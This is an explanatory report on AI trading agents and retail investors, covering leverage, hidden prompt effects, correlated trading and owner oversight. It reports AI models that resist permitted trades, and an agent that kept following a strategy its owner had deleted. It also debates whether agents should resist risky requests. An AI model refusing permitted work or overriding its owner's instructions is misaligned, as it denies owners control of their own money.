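Barton and colleagues found that owners who gave specific instructions, by setting exit conditions or asking for particular changes to settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The later paper gives the same ratio but compares these owners with "the median". That can hardly be right, because 4.2 times the overall profit rate of 16.2% is 68%, and the most successful group it reports had a rate of only 41%. That group consisted of 87 owners who never used the chat and relied on the sliders and strategy forms.

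None of this was an experiment, and owners who know enough to write "sell if it falls 20%" may also watch their accounts more closely or deposit at better times. The 87 owners are a small group, picked because they did best, and chance alone could move their rate by about ten percentage points in either direction.

Still, there is good reason to expect specific instructions to work better. An agent told to "sell if it falls 20%" only has to carry out the owner's decision, which software does well. If the instruction is just "outperform", the agent has to make a judgement that agents have not shown they can make, without knowing how much the owner is prepared to lose.

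Numerical limits can also cause problems. In tests before the tournament, Barton and colleagues told agents to allocate "up to 33%" to a coin. Some agents treated this limit as a target and kept trading to get back to it, paying a fee each time. An owner who writes "no more than 10% in any company" should therefore add that holding less is fine.

It is safer still if software outside the model enforces the limit. In the tournament, the trade size slider only added guidance to the model's prompt, but owners could also set a maximum trade size, and the system rejected any order above it. The test system built by Cai and colleagues turns an owner's words into limits of this kind:

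| Owner's description | Most in one company | Most companies held | Minimum cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None stated |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | None stated |

If one company's shares halve, a conservative owner with the largest allowed position loses 2.5% of the portfolio, and an aggressive one loses 12.5%. For longer descriptions, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model chooses the limits. If the description is contradictory or the model's confidence is low, the system flags it and uses the balanced limits. Those limits are a reasonable default for most people, but a retiree who asked for "safe investments that double my money" might care more about safety than about doubling the money.

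### Leverage that ignores the risk

DX Research Group's other system let users create agents that trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Between June and mid-August 2026, it had 500 to 599 agents in total, with about 100 active at a time. Most started with $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange.

The researchers compared the agents with 1,961 human traders on the same exchange, each with between $1,000 and $100,000:

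| | AI agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts with a gain over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Median time a position was open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| New positions betting on a price rise | About 78% | About 60% |
| Median value of positions, relative to the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |

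The trade figures cover only four days and 353 completed trades by agents. The agents bet on rising prices more often, so a falling market would have hurt them more whatever their skill. The human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out many of those who did badly, so the comparison probably makes the agents look worse than they would against ordinary customers. But the agents also lost money over the longer period from 8 June to 26 July, about $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after.

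Much of the damage came from leverage. At a leverage of five, an owner who sets aside $1,000 controls a $5,000 position, and a 20% price move in the wrong direction uses up the whole $1,000. The exchange closes the position, or *liquidates* it, shortly before that point. The agents' median leverage was five regardless of how much the asset's price had been moving:

| | Calmest sixth of positions | Most volatile sixth |
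|---|---|---|
| Typical price move in an hour | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

If each hour's move is independent of the last, these hourly moves amount to about 1.5% over a day for the calm assets and 8.6% for the volatile ones. A 20% loss in a day is therefore extremely unlikely for the calm assets but quite possible for the volatile ones. To take the same risk in both, an agent using a leverage of five for the calmest assets would need leverage below one for the most volatile, which means not borrowing at all, but these agents took larger positions.

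The owner's risk slider affected leverage less than its name suggests. Each step raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest added about 1.7. If an agent at the middle setting used a leverage of five, one at the most cautious setting would use more than four. Agents followed written instructions more closely, and when an owner named a leverage, the agent tended to use it.

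The exchange liquidated 205 of the 6,400 closed positions, and these accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing positions. Most of these, 128, belonged to agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has been rising) with the highest trading frequency, although those agents held only about 11% of the positions. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% for all other agents. Momentum agents at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions. Neither setting looks especially dangerous by itself, and nothing suggests that the owners knew what the combination would do.

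The researchers' prompts required agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did so in 45% of the cases in which they opened a position, but this did not change the position sizes they chose. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which the agent had done the calculation and 1.2% of the others, perhaps because agents mostly did it when they were about to take a large risk. A leverage cap enforced before orders reach the exchange would not depend on the model's reasoning.

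#### Gains that the agents didn't keep

About 43% of positions showed a gain of at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. Only 13% kept at least half of their largest gain. These figures may overstate the agents' mistakes. The agents typically closed positions after about two hours, so if the researchers counted the full 24 hours in every case, some gains came after the agent had sold.

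The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each position had automatically closed after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Results improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly because positions closed before the exchange could liquidate them. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable overall, so the agents also needed to make better purchases.

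All these figures probably overstate the agents' performance. The simulated accounts paid nothing for slippage (getting a worse price than the one shown) or for the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to one another. They also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would. The system also had very few users. The paper lists six of 19 as trading real money, which suggests that a small number of enthusiasts created most of the agents.

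### Instructions the owner doesn't see

The owner writes only part of the model's input. The company running the agent adds its own instructions and market data, which can matter as much as the owner's choices. On the futures platform, agents received a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. They opened 46.5% of new positions in those nine assets, about five times the share expected from random choice.

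The list of nine assets included the third-biggest gainer but not the fourth, although the two had usually risen by similar amounts. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for the gradual decline in interest from one rank to the next, the researchers estimated that being on the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06). Robinhood's list of top movers had a similar effect on people. An owner who asked the agent to search the whole market would not have known that it was choosing largely from this list.

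The order and content of the hidden instructions also matter. In a test before the tournament, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The model then mentioned fees in 74% of its decisions, up from 3%, and many agents became reluctant to trade. Another version of the prompt gave numerical guidance on how often to wait. With that version, agents at the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of their checks, compared with 10.7% at the middle setting, so an owner who turned the slider up from the middle to the highest setting would have got less trading. The researchers fixed both problems, but an owner could not have found either.

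An owner's slider settings and written instructions sometimes conflict. In the tournament, the sliders limited how much written instructions could increase trading, while on the futures platform, written instructions often overrode the frequency slider. Both approaches are defensible, but owners need to know which one applies. They also need to be sure that an instruction they delete will stop affecting the agent. One agent on the futures platform opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later, because the text remained in the agent's own notes.

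The choice of model seemed to make less difference. The researchers replayed 416 saved situations with three leading models and could not distinguish the quality of their decisions. The models did differ in consistency. When shown the same situation three times and required to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. So an owner who sees an agent make one sensible trade can't assume that the same instructions would produce it again.

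The authors build the software that surrounds these models, so they have a business interest in concluding that this software matters more than the model. But they also published heavy losses on their own platform and withdrew three of their earlier findings, which makes their results more credible than most companies' reports about their products.

### One person, two requests

A language model that takes large risks as a trading agent can give cautious advice about household finances. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva, Lin and Akuzawa collected prompts from about 950 US adults, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's answers from age 22 to 89. Only 6% of the prompts mentioned keeping money readily available, but 83% of the answers did, usually by recommending an emergency fund. The model recommended putting about 65% of savings in stocks on average, and less after age 45.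 People who held individual stocks, or assets such as gold and crypto, would have had only 2% to 3% of their wealth in them.

One 23-year-old, who earned $30,000 a year, asked how to invest for slow and fairly safe growth. The model told them to save $1,000 for emergencies and then three to six months of expenses, pay off high-interest debt, collect any matching contribution from an employer and buy a broad index fund. This advice may have been too cautious, because the saving it recommended over a lifetime would suit someone who values future spending more than spending today. The researchers suggest that this could be a form of paternalism. The results were simulated, so they don't show whether real people would follow the advice.

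Now suppose a 40-year-old with $20,000 in savings asks an agent to beat the market this year. The agent buys a concentrated portfolio of technology stocks like those that models chose for Carlin and colleagues, with a beta of 1.6. A week later the same person starts again and asks for a retirement plan. This time the agent puts 65% into an index fund and keeps the rest in savings. Ignoring interest and luck in picking stocks, the results after a year would be:

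| Market's return | "Beat the market this year" | "Plan for my retirement" |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | $26,400 | $22,600 |
| −20% | $13,600 | $17,400 |

Each portfolio is a reasonable answer to the question asked. But if the $20,000 is all this person has for retirement, the first question was the wrong one. An agent at Robinhood can read the balances of all the customer's accounts there, so it could often detect this, but it may not take it into account.

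Choukhmane told Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, that people don't write prompts the way a finance professor would. A typical request asked where to invest $50 and then $25 a month, with no mention of age, debts or what the money was for. When the researchers supplied full financial details and explicit assumptions, the advice on saving and spending improved.

Even the retirement plan can depend heavily on one answer about risk. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the details of 800 real US households and changed only how much financial risk each household said it was willing to take. Each step up among the four possible answers raised the recommended share of stocks by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points, depending on the model. For the person with $20,000, each step would move $3,900 to $5,700 into stocks. Repeating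 an identical prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

People don't answer this question consistently. In the survey that supplied the households, 41% gave a different answer two years later. Some had probably changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But in a separate study with no crisis, about a third of people changed their answers by at least two points on an eleven-point scale after six months. A human adviser who relied on the same question would have the same problem, but an agent can turn the answer into trades within seconds, before the owner can reconsider.

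### Should an agent resist a risky request?

The AI models that customers connect to Robinhood already resist trading at times. On the company's 29 July call with investors, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that "sometimes they'll fight you" and say they don't really want to trade (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He thought this was because many models weren't familiar with trading, and said Robinhood was working on it. He listed it as a source of friction, alongside the difficulty of connecting an agent.

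Tenev gave no figures and didn't say which requests the models had resisted. Removing that resistance helps a customer who wants to buy a carefully chosen index fund, but it may take away a valuable safeguard from one who wants to put emergency savings into options that expire that week.

An agent may have reason to resist an owner's request for a risky portfolio, because an owner who is willing to take a risk may not be able to afford the loss. Two people may both call themselves aggressive investors, but a 30-year-old with a secure job can recover from a large loss more easily than someone who needs the money for rent in March. Models don't always give enough weight to this difference. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients and then measured which details best predicted the results. For most of the models, the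 client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of details.

The case against agents refusing risky instructions is that the money belongs to the owner. Many Robinhood customers were using agentic accounts for experiments, according to The Information, and someone who wants to try a wild idea with $200 they can afford to lose doesn't need protection from it. Refusing can also be unsafe, because a model that won't sell during a crash could leave its owner holding a position that a stop-loss rule should have closed.

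Resistance to a client's stated preferences can also lead to more risk. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that people's answers about risk are unreliable, some models gave steadier advice but also moved cautious clients towards an average portfolio. The recommended share in stocks for clients who had said they were unwilling to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%, or from $800 to $4,400 of a $20,000 portfolio.

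Having the model ask one clarifying question before giving advice worked much better in another test by Bakshi and colleagues. If the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the mistake changed the recommended share of stocks by only 1.9 points on average, compared with 33.5 points without the question. If the client confirmed a real change in attitude, the advice still changed with it. However, the clients' replies were scripted, and a real owner who is excited about a stock may confirm anything the agent asks.

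An agent that trades unattended has to ask its questions before it starts, since its owner may be asleep when it places the first order. It could ask the 40-year-old who wants to beat the market whether they will need the $20,000 within five years and how much of it they could lose without changing their plans. If they could lose $3,000, the broker's software could stop the agent from buying once the account falls to $17,000. The owner could still try to beat the market, but they could lose more than $3,000 if prices dropped suddenly or the agent kept what it already held, so the limit would work better with an instruction to sell.

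## When many agents make the same trade

An owner's limits apply to one account, but the price that account gets also depends on what other traders do. In *correlated trading*, many accounts make the same trade at about the same time, whether or not they copy one another. If 5,000 agents decide within the same minute to buy shares in a small company, most of their owners will pay more than the price their agents saw when deciding.

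### Imitation, shared attention and shared models

Accounts can end up in the same trade in several ways. One is *imitation*, when an investor buys because others are buying, which is how copy trading is designed to work. Another is *shared attention*, when people notice the same thing and then decide separately, as Robinhood's customers did when they rushed into the day's top movers. A third is *shared models*, when people get their decisions from the same software. For example, two strangers may ask the same model for a stock likely to beat the market and both buy Nvidia, even on a day when Nvidia isn't in the news.

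The remedy depends on why the agents made the same trade. Hiding other people's trades from an agent prevents imitation, but the agent still runs on the same model as the others. Switching to a less popular model helps little if every model receives the same list of top movers. The cause can also be hard to identify afterwards. In one hour of the memecoin tournament, 1,544 agents bought the same coin. They all used the same model and had the same short list of coins, so either shared models or shared attention could explain it.

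### Why common errors add up

Suppose 150,000 agents each misjudge how much of a stock to buy, typically by $100, and are as likely to buy too little as too much. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel. If the errors have something in common, that part remains however many accounts there are:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here σ is the typical error of one account, N is the number of accounts, and ρ is the average correlation between two accounts' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Adding accounts shrinks the term divided by N but not ρ × σ².

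| Average correlation (ρ) | Typical average error per account | Typical combined error of 150,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.26 | $39,000 |
| 0.01 | $10 | $1.5 million |
| 0.25 | $50 | $7.5 million |
| 1 | $100 | $15 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice by comparing any two accounts, yet it makes the combined error almost 40 times larger. An extra $1.5 million of orders wouldn't move Nvidia's price, but it could move the price of a small stock that trades $5 million a day.

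In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly models' trades are correlated. They gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the stock's price and its value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce this variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

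Two live agents would probably be less alike than this, because the researchers averaged five answers per situation, which removes much of the random variation an owner would see. Seven models also make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. What was left is not necessarily error, since it includes sensible responses to a price trend or a shortage of cash.

Other tests found more disagreement. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave news headlines to models from six providers and found substantial, systematic differences in the returns they predicted. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* quotes a Bloomberg report on a trading contest in which models made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions". But models can disagree about most trades and still have a correlation well above 0.01. They may also resemble one another more than people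 do. In the market experiments of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the final values of AI traders' portfolios varied less than those of human traders.

Agreement among agents is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market that mixed AI agents with traders who bought and sold at random, and the more AI agents it contained, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the price ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders. The test was harsh because the comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure.

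### What changed when ChatGPT went down

To find such effects in a real market, researchers need a period when investors suddenly lose their AI tools. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting 16 to 390 minutes. The study divides each outage into five-minute windows and compares each stock with itself at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. It covers 2,340 stocks that retail investors trade actively, and identifies retail orders by the fractions of a cent in their prices.

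| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Share of stocks' price movements explained by one common movement, within industries | 20.8% to 14.1% |
| The same share across the whole market | 17.0% to 11.4% |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |
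| Spread that investors actually paid | −4.4% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −15% |

With ChatGPT available, retail investors traded more, stocks moved together more, prices swung further and trading cost slightly more. He concludes that ChatGPT gives its users similar beliefs, so they make the same mistakes instead of different ones that would have cancelled out. During outages, retail investors also had a stronger tendency to buy after overnight price falls and sell after overnight rises. Trading against recent price moves usually steadies a market.

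Sales provide some evidence that the common beliefs were wrong. When ChatGPT was available and retail investors were selling heavily, the price tended to fall further over the next 15 minutes and recover within three to five days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. The pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, but for sales as a whole this difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level at any horizon. It is clearer after removing the sales that earlier orders and price moves predict.

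Purchases showed no such reversal. Results that He presented in June 2026 even suggest that purchases made during outages did worse over the next three days, which would mean ChatGPT was helping buyers.

There are other reasons for doubt. If ChatGPT led retail investors into the same trades, their orders in a given stock should have been more one-sided when it was available. The study found no significant difference, only that the balance between buying and selling fluctuated less. The volatility effect is also suspiciously large. Retail investors account for a minority of all trading, and their trades fell by about 6%, yet market-wide volatility fell by more than a quarter. Professional investors lost ChatGPT at the same time, so they may have caused much of the change. Although the study has 1.56 million observations, its market-wide results depend on just 21 episodes.

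The data contain no individual accounts or conversations with ChatGPT, so they can't show that the people who used it were the ones who traded alike, or what it told them. Some investors probably switched to another chatbot. If so, the true effects of AI would be larger than these estimates.

### Better informed or only more alike?

An earlier study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), found much the same changes but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Trading volume, volatility and the effect of trades on prices all fell during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Cheng, Lin and Zhao argue that ChatGPT helps investors trade on real information, so less information reached prices during the outages. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

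Both readings fit the short-run evidence because good information moves prices just as mistakes do. Firms that quote prices also widen their spreads when they suspect customers are better informed. A calm market with narrow spreads may therefore mean that fewer people are making the same mistakes, or that fewer people have learned anything. To tell these apart, researchers have to check whether price changes persist.

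*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a Washington University study showing that investors can become better informed while also trading more alike. The researchers had ChatGPT judge how positive 19 years of company earnings calls were. Retail investors' trades began to match those judgements almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and mostly stopped matching them during ChatGPT outages. The judgements also predicted later returns better than an AI tool that many institutions use, so these investors seem to have gained from acting on the same interpretation of each call.

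Ecker and colleagues studied 1.7 million stock-related queries that investors sent to a large Chinese AI platform. Li reports in *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* that when investors asked more questions, trading was heavier, spreads were wider and signs of informed trading were stronger. The researchers don't claim that the questions caused these differences. Queries also rose and fell with media coverage, and Wu, another of the researchers, told CUHK Business School in *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* that AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". Shared attention and shared models can therefore reinforce each other, because the news leads many people to ask about one company on the same day and the model gives them similar answers.

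Outage studies can also disagree because they cover different people and periods. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that, in the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, trading volume fell more among institutions than among retail investors, while He's paper concentrates on retail orders. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* suggests that timing also matters. In its model, the first users of AI bring new information into prices, but their shared errors grow as more people join. The estimated benefits peaked around mid-October 2023, about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. All eight outages in the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao came before then, while He's sample continues to the end of 2024.

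Outages also measure only what happens when people lose a tool for an hour or two. Research at the University at Buffalo compared markets before and after ChatGPT's release instead. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that trading costs fell at companies whose filings ChatGPT could explain best, although retail orders there became more one-sided. Investors who can switch to another chatbot cause a further problem. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (2026) try to deal with it by covering outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and separating failures at one provider from failures at several, according to LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*

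### AI agents copy one another less than people do

Hansen and Lee (2026) tested imitation directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and all earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who buys despite a bad signal because others have bought is herding.

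The agents ran on four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In the basic version, they followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a version where the asset's value might not have changed, they did so in 97%, compared with 51% for the professionals. The agents never herded in either version, while the professionals herded in about 5% to 6% of decisions.

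The agents' reluctance to imitate others wasn't always wise. In the version with the uncertain event, earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't fully reflect, so following them can be profitable. In one round, the price was 62 after several purchases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated from its bad signal that the asset was worth 30, and chose to sell. Given what the earlier buyers probably knew, the asset was worth 83 on average, and the agent should have bought. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, agents herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. An owner who tells an agent to learn from other investors' trades could therefore cause imitation that doesn't occur by default.

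Agents can also follow a majority without such guidance. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which agents drifted towards the group's most popular choice. Groups of up to 1,000 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach agreement, though the same model never herded in the trading game. One difference is that each agent in the trading game had its own signal to act on.

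That private signal is also where the game least resembles an agentic account. Liu points out in *AI and Financial Stability* that almost all the information an AI agent has about a company is public. Two agents that read the same annual report don't have separate signals that could correct each other. They can buy the same stock without any herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, and their errors will still be correlated.

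### What correlated trading costs the owner

Harm to the market and harm to an agent's owner should be counted separately. If AI makes prices more volatile, everyone who trades bears some of the cost, including people who have never used it. The effect on any one owner may be tiny. On a stock with a spread of 10 basis points, the 4.4% difference that He measured comes to about 2 cents on a $1,000 purchase. But an owner can lose much more on a single trade, even when the market looks normal.

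An agent can read a news article correctly and still buy too late to profit, because others have already moved the price. Feng, Liang and Gan (2026), in *Track or Follow?*, found that 72% of online news items about company earnings appeared after the company had filed its results. A language model's judgements of the news had a correlation of 0.119 with the market's reaction to the event, but only 0.023 when the reaction was measured from the first trade after the news item appeared.

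Other agents make the delay more expensive. Suppose a stock is worth $20 and the first agents to read an article push its price to $20.60. An owner whose agent buys at that price loses 2.9% if the stock falls back to $20. The trade may look good at first because later agents push the price up further. CFA Institute warns that when many models trade on the same false signal, their buying can make the signal appear valid for a time.

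Selling with the crowd can cost even more, because buyers offer the best price for only a limited number of shares. Suppose buyers are offering $10.00 for 1,000 shares of a small company, $9.80 for the next 1,000 and $9.50 for 2,000 more. An owner who sells 100 shares alone gets $10.00 a share. If 40 agents each sell 100 shares at once, they get $9.70 a share on average, and half of them get $9.50. A limit order, which sets the lowest price the owner will accept, can prevent a sale at $9.50 but may leave the owner holding the stock as it falls further.

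How bad this gets depends partly on the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested three models in 108 market situations, such as a falling price or a position that had already lost money, and found that they responded differently to price changes alone. A model that sells because the price is falling can deepen a crash it didn't start. A model that ignores prices can't do that, but it can still start a crash by reacting to a headline, even a false one. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes.

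Owners may also lose money because their agents are predictable. A trading firm can give the same models the same news and estimate what thousands of agents are about to buy. If many of those agents run just after the market opens, the firm can buy a minute earlier and sell to them. If this raises the price by 0.2%, each owner would pay an extra $2 on a $1,000 purchase, about 100 times the 2 cents from the wider spread. The firm doesn't need to see anyone's orders or know more about the company than the agents do.

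### When models place the orders

People take time to act on advice, and they don't follow all of it. Chong reports that trading volume did not fall until about 30 minutes after a ChatGPT outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to think about trades rather than to place them. Some people read ChatGPT's answer and buy an hour later, some buy less than it suggests, and many do nothing.

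Agents remove much of that variation. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a company after the same announcement, and 5% of them buy at some point during the trading day. That makes 500 orders, or little more than one a minute. If 10,000 agents with open mandates reach the same conclusion and all buy within five minutes, they place 2,000 orders a minute. For now, Robinhood's agentic accounts hold only $250 million, which limits their effect on the share prices of large companies, but $5 million of purchases in a few minutes would move the prices of many small ones.

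Differences between mandates help spread the orders out. An agent told to hold 30% in cash won't trade like one told to buy whatever is rising. But many owners will start from the broker's examples, and a standing rule can produce correlated trades without any judgement by a model. Everyone who uses Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock after a 2% fall will buy at about the same price. This may be harmless or even steady the price, because they are buying as the price falls. A popular rule to *sell* after a 2% fall would push the price down further and might trigger other owners' rules to sell after a 5% fall.

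Outages also become more dangerous. When ChatGPT fails, someone who uses it for advice can still sell a falling stock. But someone who relies on an agent to watch the stock may not notice that the agent has stopped, and thousands of others using the same model will lose their protection at the same moment. A stop-loss order already placed with the broker would still work.

A broker that runs the agents can see when their orders coincide, which no single owner can. It could start each agent at a random time within the hour and limit the agents' combined daily purchases of a small company's shares. A random delay would rarely cost the owner much when the market has already absorbed the news behind the trade. Delaying a stop-loss order would be a poor idea, because the owner can lose a lot more money in half an hour.

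## Whether owners keep watching

To stop a faulty agent, an owner first has to notice the fault. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It is easy to confuse with justified trust because the owner isn't looking in either case. Suppose an agent makes 40 trades a day and one in 200 is a mistake, such as buying the wrong company. That is about one mistake a week. If a mistake typically costs $2, the owner has good reason not to spend 20 minutes a day reading every order, but if it costs $500, not looking is complacent.

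Owners rarely know the error rate, though, and can only learn it by checking. An owner who checked ten random trades a week would find one of these mistakes about every 20 weeks.

*Automation bias* means following a system's wrong recommendation, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. It can affect even owners who review every trade. For example, an agent might confuse two companies with similar names, and the owner might read the order and approve it without catching the mistake.

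### Why people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people supervising automated systems. People became complacent when they had other tasks to do at the same time, and more so when the system had been reliable. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

Both conditions are likely in an agentic account. Many owners have jobs, and part of the appeal of delegating is being able to do something else. An agent that has worked well for three months will probably get less attention than it did in its first week, even if its next mistake would cost just as much. A bad trade is also harder to recognise than an overheating engine, because a sensible trade can lose money too.

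Some of the best evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to CFA UK. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic cautions that some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

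The experienced users were still paying attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. That suggests a sensible change from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, although new users had less need to interrupt because they could refuse a bad step. Robinhood's built-in agents also start with approvals switched on, and many customers will probably switch them off as they get used to the agent. But programmers can run the finished code to see whether it works, while Robinhood's customers will have no equally quick way to tell whether the agent's trades were good.

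### Accepting a wrong answer

Approving trades helps only if people can reject bad ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a similar ability using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

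Participants answered seven such questions, and most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including questions on which they didn't consult it.

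Across all three experiments with 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer accepted it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but still answered incorrectly.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, chatbot users' average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. Some of the increase was justified, because chatbot users got more questions right overall, about 51% against 46%. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it did not fall significantly when people received more wrong answers.

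In one of the other two experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate, but they accepted wrong answers about as often as before. In the other, people earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right, which raised the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. The owner of an agentic account has money at stake but doesn't get such immediate feedback. Because the experiment introduced payment and feedback together, it doesn't show how much payment alone would help.

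Powell points out in *Cognitive surrender* that these were puzzles, whereas feedback on investment decisions can take years. He adds that no study has yet followed the long-term results of investors who use AI.

An experiment with a financial task found more resistance. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their own. Most (81%) made changes. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, but on average they went only about halfway.

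Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations reached people's final portfolios. If one model recommended putting 80% in risky funds and another 40%, their users would end up roughly 15 percentage points apart. If agents carried out the recommendations, the accounts would be the full 40 points apart. Because people follow advice only partly, bad advice harms them less, and they lose that protection when an agent trades unattended.

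Participants may have held back because they had already chosen a portfolio and could compare it with the AI's. An owner approving trades usually sees only the agent's choice, which is closer to the setup in the puzzle experiments. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference in the pension experiment, so showing owners the agent's reasoning before they approve a trade may not make them more careful.

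### Looking away when prices fall

Investors also tend to check their accounts less when they expect bad news, which researchers call the *ostrich effect*. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied 100,000 retirement accounts at the US fund company Vanguard in 2007 and 2008. Logins were 9.5% lower on days after the market had fallen, and they dropped by about 4% for each ten-point rise in the VIX, the index of expected volatility. But after daily falls of more than about 3%, people looked more.

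People also look away from losses they already know about. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) used records from the UK broker Barclays Stockbroking to see how often customers logged in during the five trading days after buying a stock. Customers were about five percentage points more likely to log in if the stock had risen the day before than if it hadn't. The gap shrank to about 1.5 points after accounting for the market and the customer's other holdings.

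In a separate experiment, the same researchers emailed investors about how their largest holding had performed, then offered to pay them for answering questions about it. Investors whose stock had gained were 20.8% more likely to respond. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had less effect on the response rate than whether the stock had gained or lost.

People who trade by hand can't panic and sell without logging in. The Barclays customers logged in less when a recent purchase had lost money, so they bought and sold less. Sicherman and colleagues suggest that looking away may protect some investors from overreacting to a fall. An agentic account removes this protection, because the agent keeps trading while the owner looks away.

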